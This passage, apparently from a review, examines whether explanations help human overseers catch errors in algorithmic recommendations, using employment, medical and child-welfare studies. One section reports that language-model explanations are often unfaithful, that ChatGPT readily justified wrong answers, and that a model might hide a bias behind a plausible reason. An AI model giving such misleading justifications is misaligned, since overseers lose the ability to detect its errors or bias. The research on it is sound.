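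If managers, advisers and clients disagree about the goal, they will also disagree about how useful an explanation is, and the mathematics can't determine which of them is right. More information can also do harm in such cases, as Xu showed with a model of delegation.

### Whether proof of accuracy is enough

If explanations of predictions often add so little, a service might ask whether its overseers need them. Some philosophers hold that proof of a system's accuracy is enough, while others say that important decisions require explanations. Buijsman (2026) sets out both positions in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*.

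The case for accuracy is that if an opaque system makes fewer mistakes than an understandable one, choosing the understandable one harms somebody. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and human experts can't fully explain their own judgments either. Some defenders of this view require more than good test results. They would reject software that rated people's criminality from photographs, because experts know that faces are not a reliable sign of criminality. Krishnan, another defender, argues that preventing discrimination doesn't require explanations either, since anyone with access to the results can compare them between groups.

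Buijsman replies that the accuracy of the final decision is what matters. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The software helping them was right 86% of the time, but they were right only 53.9% of the time with its help, compared with 55.5% without it, because they usually kept their own answer when the software gave a different one. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, likewise argue that an assessment of reliability must cover the person and the computer together and take the ethical stakes into account.

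This is a good reason not to rely on the software's accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman accepts that common explanation methods have brought little or no improvement in experiments. He is hopeful partly because, in a few studies, explanations fitted to the task made the output easier to check.

An accurate prediction can also be a bad guide to action. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. These patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who relied on the score to decide who needed intensive care could have made a fatal mistake. Testing the model on past records would not reveal the problem, but an explanation that listed asthma as a favourable factor might make someone suspicious. An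 employment score could mislead in the same way if some clients had found work only because the service gave them extra help.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that developers can prove a medical model accurate and fair without explaining it, but they value explanations for what doctors can learn from them. In their example, a doctor prefers one treatment and the model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and discovers a genetic risk she had overlooked. In another case, she might discover that the model had used ethnicity wrongly. Lim and colleagues treat this as one reason to prefer explainable models, though a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh it. The benefit also depends on the explanation accurately describing how the model works, which they say may not be possible for the models most worth using.

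*Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) takes a position between the two sides. It proposes giving doctors cues about whether to trust each piece of advice, such as a confidence score, a warning that the patient is unlike those the model learned from, and relevant past cases.

Other arguments for explanations would apply even if the software were never wrong. According to Buijsman, Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to stand up for their own interests, and Lazar argues that power over people is legitimate only if those who hold it can explain its use. Both arguments concern the people affected by decisions, so they apply to overseers only when an overseer has to give the reasons.

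Proof of accuracy can help a service decide whether to use a system, but it doesn't help an overseer much with a particular case. An adviser who knows only that the scores are right 85% of the time can't tell which ones are wrong. Unless she has information of her own, her best option is probably to follow the score every time, and then her review adds nothing.

Buijsman's solution is to use opaque software for tasks other than recommending the final decision. For example, one medical system suggests tests that would reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results. Similarly, a health insurer's software approves straightforward claims and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing any AI advice and can therefore explain each rejection.

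An employment service could adapt the sepsis system fairly easily. Its software could suggest which facts an adviser should check with a client, and the adviser could then explain her decision without mentioning a score. The insurer's approach would be harder to copy because each automatic approval would use part of a fixed budget for courses.

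## Explaining why a case received its recommendation

Software for overseers usually recommends a decision and gives reasons for it. The reasons may be a list of weighted factors, a set of similar past cases, a change that would have reversed the result, or a paragraph written by a language model. Each form can expose some errors and conceal others. Suppose a model estimates that the woman who wants to retrain as a laboratory technician has a 20% chance of finding work within three months, and her service refuses expensive courses to anyone below 25%.

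### Dividing a score among its factors

SHAP, one of the common feature attribution methods, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. It treats the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S is any set of them that leaves out i, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S have this client's values and the others vary as they do among clients in general. The last bracket is the change in that average from adding i to S. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the features could be added.

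Suppose the model uses only age and time out of work.

| Features with the client's own values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Age (47) | 40% |
| Time out of work (two years) | 35% |
| Both | 20% |

If age is added first, it lowers the prediction from 50% to 40%, or by 10 points. If it is added second, it lowers the prediction from 35% to 20%, or by 15 points. Its share is the average, −12.5 points. Time out of work lowers the prediction by 15 points if it is added first and 20 if it is added second, so its share is −17.5 points. The two shares add up to the 30-point difference between the average client and this one.

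An adviser who sees these two numbers can catch a factual error that matters. For example, if the client actually worked part-time for one of the two years, the largest deduction is based on a mistake. She might also notice a factor that makes no sense, as a doctor might with the pneumonia model that counted asthma in a patient's favour.

But the chart leaves out the client's evening classes in chemistry, because the model has no feature for them. It also doesn't show that the model penalises age more heavily for people who have been out of work. And an adviser could easily misread −17.5 as what the client would gain if she had no gap in her career. The number is relative to clients in general, many of whom also have gaps.

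### Past cases, reversals and written reasons

Instead of numbers, the software could show the five past clients whose records most resemble hers, one of whom found work within three months. The adviser might notice that all five left their jobs because of their own illness, while this client left hers to care for her father, which would be a good reason to doubt the comparison. However, the software can only match people on recorded features, and their outcomes depend partly on what the service did for them. If none of the five took a course, the adviser can learn little from their records about how a course would affect her.

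A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would reverse the result, such as "with one more year of experience, the service would recommend the course". Unlike an attribution, it refers to the recommendation and its threshold. It shows the adviser that the client is close to the threshold. If the client has an unrecorded year of work in a pharmacy, the recommendation is probably wrong.

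Usually many different changes would each reverse a result, but the software shows only one or two. If the client would also have got the course had she been a man, software that lists only things a client can change would not show this. It may also be impossible to make the suggested change without changing something else. For example, by the time the client has another year of experience, her age will also have changed, to 48.

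A language model could write that "a two-year absence and little recent experience reduce her prospects". The adviser can check this text against the file and spot a false statement or a contradiction. But unless the text includes figures, it doesn't show how much each factor counted, and it may leave out the factor that counted most.

If an adviser has the case file, an attribution or a counterfactual can help her only by making up for what she misses in it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much it helps in practice.

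### The meta-analysis

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. Many experiments tested several conditions and so contributed more than one effect size. The experiments were reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023.

On average, people with AI help performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the software gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

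That result covers explanations of every kind, so one useful method could go unnoticed among several useless ones. The analysis also measures overall performance, which can stay the same if people catch more errors but reject more good advice.

Relative skill mattered much more. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. If so, the Swiss caseworkers who seemed no better than chance at choosing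 programmes would have trouble using even a well-explained recommendation.

### Experiments with professionals

Most experiments recruit members of the public. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice, and 20 of them used novices. The interventions tested, including explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

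*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* is one of the larger experiments with professionals. In it, 101 American radiologists, with 13.6 years of experience on average, diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and scans. Some worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

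Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the brief version. The paper attributes this mainly to doctors being better able to judge the advice, but its figures only partly support that. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, doctors followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the brief version 30.6% of the time. The step-by-step reasoning seems to have made doctors more likely to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice.

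The step-by-step advice was also more accurate, at 80% against 75%. The results still favoured it after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But in cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

A much smaller study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested explanations of recommended insulin doses on eight clinicians, using the records of 40 patients. It found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. A study with eight participants could easily miss a useful effect.

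### Experiments on decisions about individuals

Two experiments with the public used tasks closer to an employment adviser's. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, so that the university could offer those students extra support. The analysis covered 283 participants, who made a first choice, saw the software's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some also saw a feature attribution, shown as a bar chart, text or coloured highlighting in the student's data.

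The software's suggestions were right in 11 of 15 cases, or 73%. Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% at the end, about as often as if they had always followed the software. When a suggestion differed from their first answer, they changed their answer in 48% of the cases where the suggestion was right and 34% of those where it was wrong.

Text was the most persuasive format for people with no experience of AI. They switched to the software's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so reading the reasons hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with experience of AI switched less often, 51.1% of the time when the software was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. These subgroup figures are descriptive, and Spillner and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance.

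The other experiment tested explanatory paragraphs written by a language model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and the model's prediction. Most also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

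None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. People who saw a neutral explanation with the model's predictions followed them more often than people who saw only the predictions, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. Of the people who saw only predictions, 30% outperformed the model, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% of those who saw the two persuasive styles of explanation, though this difference could be due to chance.

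### Why reasons often fail to expose errors

One likely cause is that people take the presence of reasons as a sign of competence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with the answers of a fictional assistant that was right half the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, adding an explanation raised people's ratings of how well justified the answers were from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones.

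Persuasive explanations of wrong advice may create unwarranted trust, a risk that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". The dropout experiment suggests that the form of an explanation can matter as much as its content here. Highlighting, bar charts and texts all conveyed the same attributions, but only the charts and texts made people significantly more likely to switch.

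Checking also takes time, and people often don't think it worthwhile. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In that case the software's recommendation had matched everyone's first choice, and in general people spent only about half as long on their final decision when the two matched. This seriously limits oversight, because an adviser who has made the same mistake as the software most needs a warning but has the least reason to read the explanation.

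The third possible cause is that many explanations don't let people check the answer. The technician's adviser can check the facts behind the 30-point deduction but can't check its size without data on many other clients. When an explanation gives step-by-step reasoning about a logic problem, by contrast, a reader can test each step against the question.

Three experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, fit this idea. In one, 27 people tried to find the missing panel in visual patterns. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Adding the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In another, with 100 people, every form of AI support led to better results than working alone, but none was significantly better than the answer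 by itself.

The third experiment used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Eighty people, 20 in each group, saw answers that were right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
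| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's reasons improved both kinds of decision, and the readers who saw them were the only group to beat the software's own 60%. Being able to check the reasons can't fully explain this, because readers could also check the experts' reasons, which helped much less. The groups were small, and even the best one missed more than half of the wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues conclude only that the right form of support depends on the task.

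### When people relied less on wrong advice

Kim and colleagues found two features of explanations that reduced over-reliance. One was visible inconsistency. For example, an explanation might claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then give figures that work out at about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by accident in 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Inconsistency is also an unreliable safeguard, because a better writer, human or machine, would make the same wrong answer sound consistent.

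The other was sources, meaning links to pages about the question. The first two columns below come from the experiment. The other columns show how often people would be right overall if they responded to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, but the assistant was right 50% or 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if half the answers are right | Accuracy if 90% are right |
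|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Showing people only the sources protected them best against wrong answers. But when the assistant is accurate, an explanation that makes people more trusting can still raise overall accuracy, because most of the answers they accept are right. A service therefore has to decide whether it wants the highest overall accuracy or fewer accepted errors, since the two goals can require different screens.

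For an employment service, the equivalent of a source might be a link from "two years out of work" to the record behind it. Many advisers might never open it. In the experiment, 189 of the 308 participants clicked on no sources, and people who clicked spent about twice as long on the question.

Learning how cases turned out may also help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis. Only 10 of the 74 told people the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people had both, the pair did better by an estimated 0.3, but that estimate is based on 24 effect sizes and has a plausible range of −0.18 to 0.48.

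No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies could account for the difference. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues also casts doubt on the role of feedback, because everyone received it after each case and the explanations still didn't improve accuracy. Perhaps 20 cases were too few to learn from. Employment advisers often never find out what happened to their clients, so they would probably learn even more slowly.

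### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

A wrong recommendation can lead people to change a correct answer. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer questions about diabetes meal planning, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 initially correct answers.

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI" to replace software that recommends a single answer and justifies it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes evaluative AI as software that supplies evidence for and against each option, while the person chooses which options to explore and makes the decision. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies this to skin cancer with a tool that shows the evidence in an image for and against each possible diagnosis.

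That tool and *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) both use a measure called the weight of evidence. In its standard form, it is the logarithm of how much more common a fact is when a hypothesis is true than when it is false:

weight = log [ P(fact, if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact, if it is false) ]

Suppose the hypothesis is that the would-be technician would gain from the course. If 30% of past clients who gained had recently studied in their own time, compared with 10% of those who didn't gain, her evening classes have a weight of log 3, or about 1.1 in favour. If 40% of those who gained had been out of work for two years, compared with 60% of the others, her time out of work has a weight of log ⅔, or about 0.4 against.

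An ordinary system would combine these into a recommendation. If 40 of every 100 clients gain from the course and the two facts are independent, the client's odds of gaining rise from 40:60 to 80:60, a chance of 57%. An evaluative system would show the adviser both weights and leave the judgement to her. The adviser might know that the absence was for family care and give it less weight.

With only two options, an adviser can add up the weights and work out what the software would have recommended, so leaving out the recommendation hides little. The approach is more useful when she is choosing among a course, a work placement and a wage subsidy, because she can consider the case for an option that a single recommendation would have led her to ignore.

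The results so far are disappointing. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a version that showed people evidence only when they asked for it. Their decisions did not improve significantly, and they made limited use of the evidence. They also seemed to think in much the same way as people using ordinary systems. Advisers who don't read the reasons for one recommendation may be no more willing to read the evidence on three options.

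Listing several options is also not a safeguard by itself. In the radiology experiment, doctors who saw a ranked list of diagnoses followed a wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time, far more often than doctors who saw a single diagnosis. This suggests that doctors can treat the first option in a ranking as a recommendation. The experiment was not a fair test of Miller's idea, however, because the list put the most likely diagnosis first and gave justifications instead of evidence for and against each diagnosis.

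### Whether written reasons reflect what produced the output

A paragraph from a language model may explain why an answer is correct without describing how the model reached it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what produced the output. The difference matters to an overseer looking for bias, because a model might mark the technician down for her sex and then plausibly give her time out of work as the reason.

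Kim and colleagues concluded in 2025 that users cannot reliably judge whether an explanation faithfully describes how a model reached its answer without access to the model's internal workings, and that research had often found such explanations unfaithful. Nine of the 16 people they interviewed still believed that ChatGPT's answers showed, at least partly, how it had reached them. The step-by-step format convinced some of them, and the sources convinced others.

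A fluent justification is weak evidence that an answer is right. To prepare their materials, these researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct, then why the wrong answer was correct, and it produced a plausible paragraph both times. Marusich and colleagues likewise got neutral, persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations by changing only the last instruction to the model, and its predictions stayed the same in 111 of 116 cases. The strength of the language depended on the instruction, so it did not indicate how likely the prediction was to be right.

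A service can partly test whether the written reasons are complete by changing one fact in a file and submitting it again. If the recommendation changes when "female" becomes "male" but neither paragraph mentions sex, the reasons have left out something that affected the result. Finding no such case is weaker evidence that the reasons are complete, because there are too many combinations of facts to try them all.

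Alternatively, a statistical model can calculate the score, and the language model can be used only to put its attributions into words. Marusich and colleagues describe one such system, Explingo, in which one language model writes up SHAP values and another grades the text for accuracy and completeness, among other things. For the technician, a checker could confirm that the paragraph mentions both her age and her time out of work, and gives more importance to her time out of work. The adviser would then know which recorded facts had lowered the score, but would still have to ask to find out about the evening classes.

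## Telling overseers where the algorithm fails and what it cannot see

The technician's adviser will ask about evening classes only if she knows, or guesses, that the model has no record of them. The model lacks this information for every client, so the service can tell advisers once instead of repeating it for each case. It can also explain once what the model predicts, which people's data it was trained on and where it tends to be wrong.

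In the 2019 study *"Hello AI"*, Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI assistant's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular diagnosis, the pathologists wanted to know the assistant's known strengths and limitations, its medical point of view and what its developers had designed it to optimise. They compared this to what they know about a colleague when they seek a second opinion. The study involved an older generation of software and did not measure whether having this information improved the pathologists' diagnoses.

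### Average accuracy and the client at hand

Suppose an employment service has 1,000 clients, 100 of whom are returning to work after caring for a relative. A model's recommendations are right for 85% of the 1,000.

| Clients | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 returning from family care | 58 | 42 | 58% |
| 900 others | 792 | 108 | 88% |
| All 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 85% |

For the returning carers, the model does little better than a coin toss. An adviser with time for 100 long interviews would come across about 15 wrong recommendations if she picked clients at random, but 42 if she picked the carers.

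It also helps overseers to know which kind of recommendation is wrong more often. Suppose the model recommends refusing a course to 70 of the carers and is wrong about 35 of them, while it recommends a course for the other 30 and is wrong about 7. An adviser then has more reason to check the refusals. But reversing all 70 would correct 35 mistakes and make 35 new ones, so she still needs facts about each client to decide.

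Figures for small groups are uncertain. An accuracy of 58% measured on 100 people is compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 68%. With only 20 people, the range would be roughly 36% to 80%, which is too wide to be much use. A service should therefore give advisers the number of cases behind each figure.

Even a well-measured error rate describes only the people in the test data, who may differ from today's clients. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a model that social workers in a Colorado county used from late 2020, although its developers had trained it on child welfare reports from 2010 to 2014. The researchers checked the model against hospital records that the developers had never had, and found that higher scores were associated with more harm to children. Without such a check, an overseer has little reason to assume that an old error rate still holds.

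### Calibration and confidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome happens. For every probability p,

P(outcome, given a prediction of p) = p

If a calibrated model gives 100 clients a 20% chance of finding work, about 20 of them will find it. But a model can be calibrated without being useful. If 40% of all clients find work, a model that gives everyone a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help an adviser tell which clients are more likely to find work.

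A model can also be calibrated overall but wrong about a group. Suppose it gives each of 200 clients a 20% chance of finding work, and 40 of them do, as predicted. Of the 200, 40 are returning carers, and 16 of those carers (40%) find work, compared with 24 of the other 160 clients (15%). A service that refuses expensive courses to anyone with a predicted chance below 25% would refuse all 40 carers, although their actual rate as a group is well above that threshold.

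Calibrated probabilities could in principle help overseers decide which predictions to check most closely. If predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and so on down the scale, then a prediction made with 55% confidence deserves more scrutiny. In practice, people seem to make little use of such figures. Berger and colleagues note that, in the large meta-analysis of human-AI combinations, showing the AI's confidence did not lead people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. In the experiment with law school admission questions, people who saw a probability for each option did no better than those who saw only the answer.

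One reason may be that people overestimate how precise their own information is. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people respond too little to AI predictions mainly for this reason, and less because they distrust the AI. The best policy in their analysis automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, although showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. This policy would be risky for an employment service, because automating confident refusals would remove the conversation in which an adviser hears about the evening classes.

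Overseers can also misread the scale of a score. The Colorado tool scored each child from 1 to 20 and displayed the probability behind the score, which was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Someone who takes 15 out of 20 to mean "probably" therefore greatly overestimates the probability. The workers knew that the probabilities did not rise evenly with the scores, but in their meetings they seem to have discussed only the scores.

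### What the model predicts and what it never receives

The Colorado score predicted how likely the agency was to place a child in foster care within two years. The developers chose this outcome because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records. But the workers had to decide whether to investigate a new report, and the model did not use that report's allegation. A child whose family had a long history with the agency could therefore get a high score even when the latest report described nothing unlawful.

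An overseer who knows what the model leaves out can take it into account. Suppose the model leaves out the would-be technician's evening classes and gives her a 20% chance of finding work, or odds of 1 to 4. If recent study is three times as common among clients who find work as among otherwise similar clients who don't, her classes triple the odds, to 3 to 4, which is a chance of about 43%.

An overseer who doesn't know what the model already includes may count the same fact twice. Suppose another client's 31% chance already reflects his two years out of work. If his adviser marks him down again for the gap by multiplying his odds by two-thirds, she arrives at 23% and refuses him a course he qualified for under the 25% rule. A list of the model's inputs would prevent this mistake, even if it didn't give their weights.

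A list of what the algorithm cannot see does not help to tell an adviser's private knowledge from prejudice. "The model hasn't met her" is true whether the adviser has learned about a job offer or dislikes the client's accent. If local employers discriminate, the accent might even help predict the outcome, but the service may not want its advisers to act on that. Requiring a specific fact for each override, as the caseworker's role description does, would expose some of these cases, though people can find respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

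### Teaching people to use what only they know

People often combine their own estimate with an algorithm's by taking a weighted average:

final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's estimate

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight w whether or not they know something it doesn't. Suppose a model gives each of two clients a 20% chance of finding work. The first has told his adviser about a conditional job offer, so she puts his chance at 80%. She has only a hunch that the second client's chance is 40%. If she always averages her estimate with the model's, she ends up at 50% for the first client, which is probably too low, and 30% for the second, which is too high if her hunch rests on nothing new.

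In the first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions, and averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In the second, telling people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, reduced errors by 25%. In the third, teaching people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced errors by 34%. These are large gains from simple measures, but participants were forecasting sales, so they had no clients who might arouse their sympathy or prejudice.

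A service could apply the same lesson in its forms. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it lacks, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this produces more accurate predictions because human forecasts contain random error. An adviser with nothing to add would enter zero, so her hunch about the second client would not affect the forecast.

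*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which 664 people estimated house prices. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that lacked three of them: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. One group was not told this, one was told once at the start, and one got a reminder with every house. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the real price after each, and then estimated 12 more without feedback.

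The repeated reminders led participants with more experience of browsing homes, who otherwise tended to rely on their own reading of the facts, to combine the model's prediction with the missing facts. But their accuracy did not improve significantly. On average, participants came closer to the true price than the model did, by $17,466 with no notice, $15,560 with the single notice and $20,226 with reminders. The single notice increased errors among people with less experience. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it made these participants adjust their estimates without helping them do it well.

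The group without a notice may have already known most of what it would have told them. They had only eight facts per house to consider and saw the right price after each practice round, so they could work out for themselves that bathrooms and finish mattered. A reminder might help more when an adviser has a long file to read and gets no feedback, but nobody has shown that with this design.

### Call workers in Allegheny County

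The best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When somebody reports possible child neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker recommends whether to "screen in" the report for investigation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to score the family from 1 to 20. The county's human services department says the tool is meant to help staff miss fewer children at risk, make fewer needless investigations and use data more consistently (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

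For part of the tool's first 17 months, a technical fault fed it wrong inputs, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had noticed real risks.

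Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. The tool marked reports at the top of the scale as "mandatory", and dismissing one required a supervisor's approval. Workers screened in 66% of all reports with this label and 57% of those given it by mistake. Below the top of the scale, an inflated score made no clear difference.

The workers did respond to the tool, which matters because workers who ignored the scores completely would also have appeared to correct them. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still open the underlying records, which were correct, and had learned to read them before the tool existed. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. The study also concerns a computing fault, which is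 easier to discover from the records than a correctly computed score that is misleading for a particular family.

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors. Most knew little about how the algorithmic tool that scored reports worked or which data it used, although many had used it for years. The county had published documentation but deliberately told its workers little, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The workers taught themselves how the tool behaved by betting on scores before they appeared and rerunning reports with one relative left out.

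| What workers believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | They did |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely true |
| More people on a report means a higher score | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | The model stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
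| The current allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Broad categories of allegation had counted since 2018 |

The mistaken beliefs could affect families, because a worker who thinks that a mother's benefit payments have inflated her score may discount a score that reflects something else. Secrecy also did not prevent manipulation. One participant described holding back when entering allegation types to avoid raising the score unfairly.

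Some of the workers' corrections drew on facts that the model lacked. In one case it counted a father's record against a child, but the worker knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Workers also recognised parents who kept reporting each other during a custody dispute. Other corrections concerned how much weight to give facts that the model had. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to a child's present situation. That may be right for a parent who has clearly changed, but a model trained on thousands of families probably gives a better estimate of how much old convictions matter in general.

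### What has happened since

Allegheny County has revised the model several times since late 2018. For many reports at the extremes of risk, workers now see a "high risk" or "low risk" message with no number. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared almost 80,000 neglect reports from before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about White children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

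One of the researchers, Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, so the team was not fully independent of it. The effect was also concentrated among high-risk reports, where investigation is the default, so the default may explain more of the effect than any improvement in the workers' understanding. An updated abstract of the glitch study, reposted by The Talking Machines, reports that disparities did not change after the tool was introduced, but were much smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced. Rittenhouse and colleagues call comparisons with the algorithm alone purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to run without people.

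The tool remains controversial. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings.

Randomised trials of similar tools elsewhere have had good results. In the Colorado trial, which covered 4,681 children, teams of social workers could see the scores for some families but not for others. Access to the scores reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21% without increasing the number of investigations. In Northampton County, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo found in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* that showing supervisors a score led to more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment.

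The Colorado workers knew the model's inputs and what it predicted, but not why a particular child scored high or low. Their notes suggest that the score freed them to think about what it left out, such as recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills list the workers' knowledge of the inputs among the likely reasons for the success. But the same workers decided the cases with and without scores, so the trial measured the effect of seeing the scores, not the effect of knowing the inputs.

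### Training before use

The Colorado workers also practised on examples where following the score would be a mistake. In one, a child had no history, and so little to raise the score, but there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. In another, a child with a long history probably had a high score, but the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Each example teaches workers a rule about what the model leaves out, which they can apply to new families.

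For the employment service, a rule might read: "The model underrates people returning from family care. Before refusing them a course, ask about recent study, part-time work and job offers." This rule identifies a group that an adviser can recognise, the direction of the error and the facts that could settle the case. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment in which explaining an AI's weaknesses to people improved their joint performance with it on a control task, though a moving control task is quite different from an interview.

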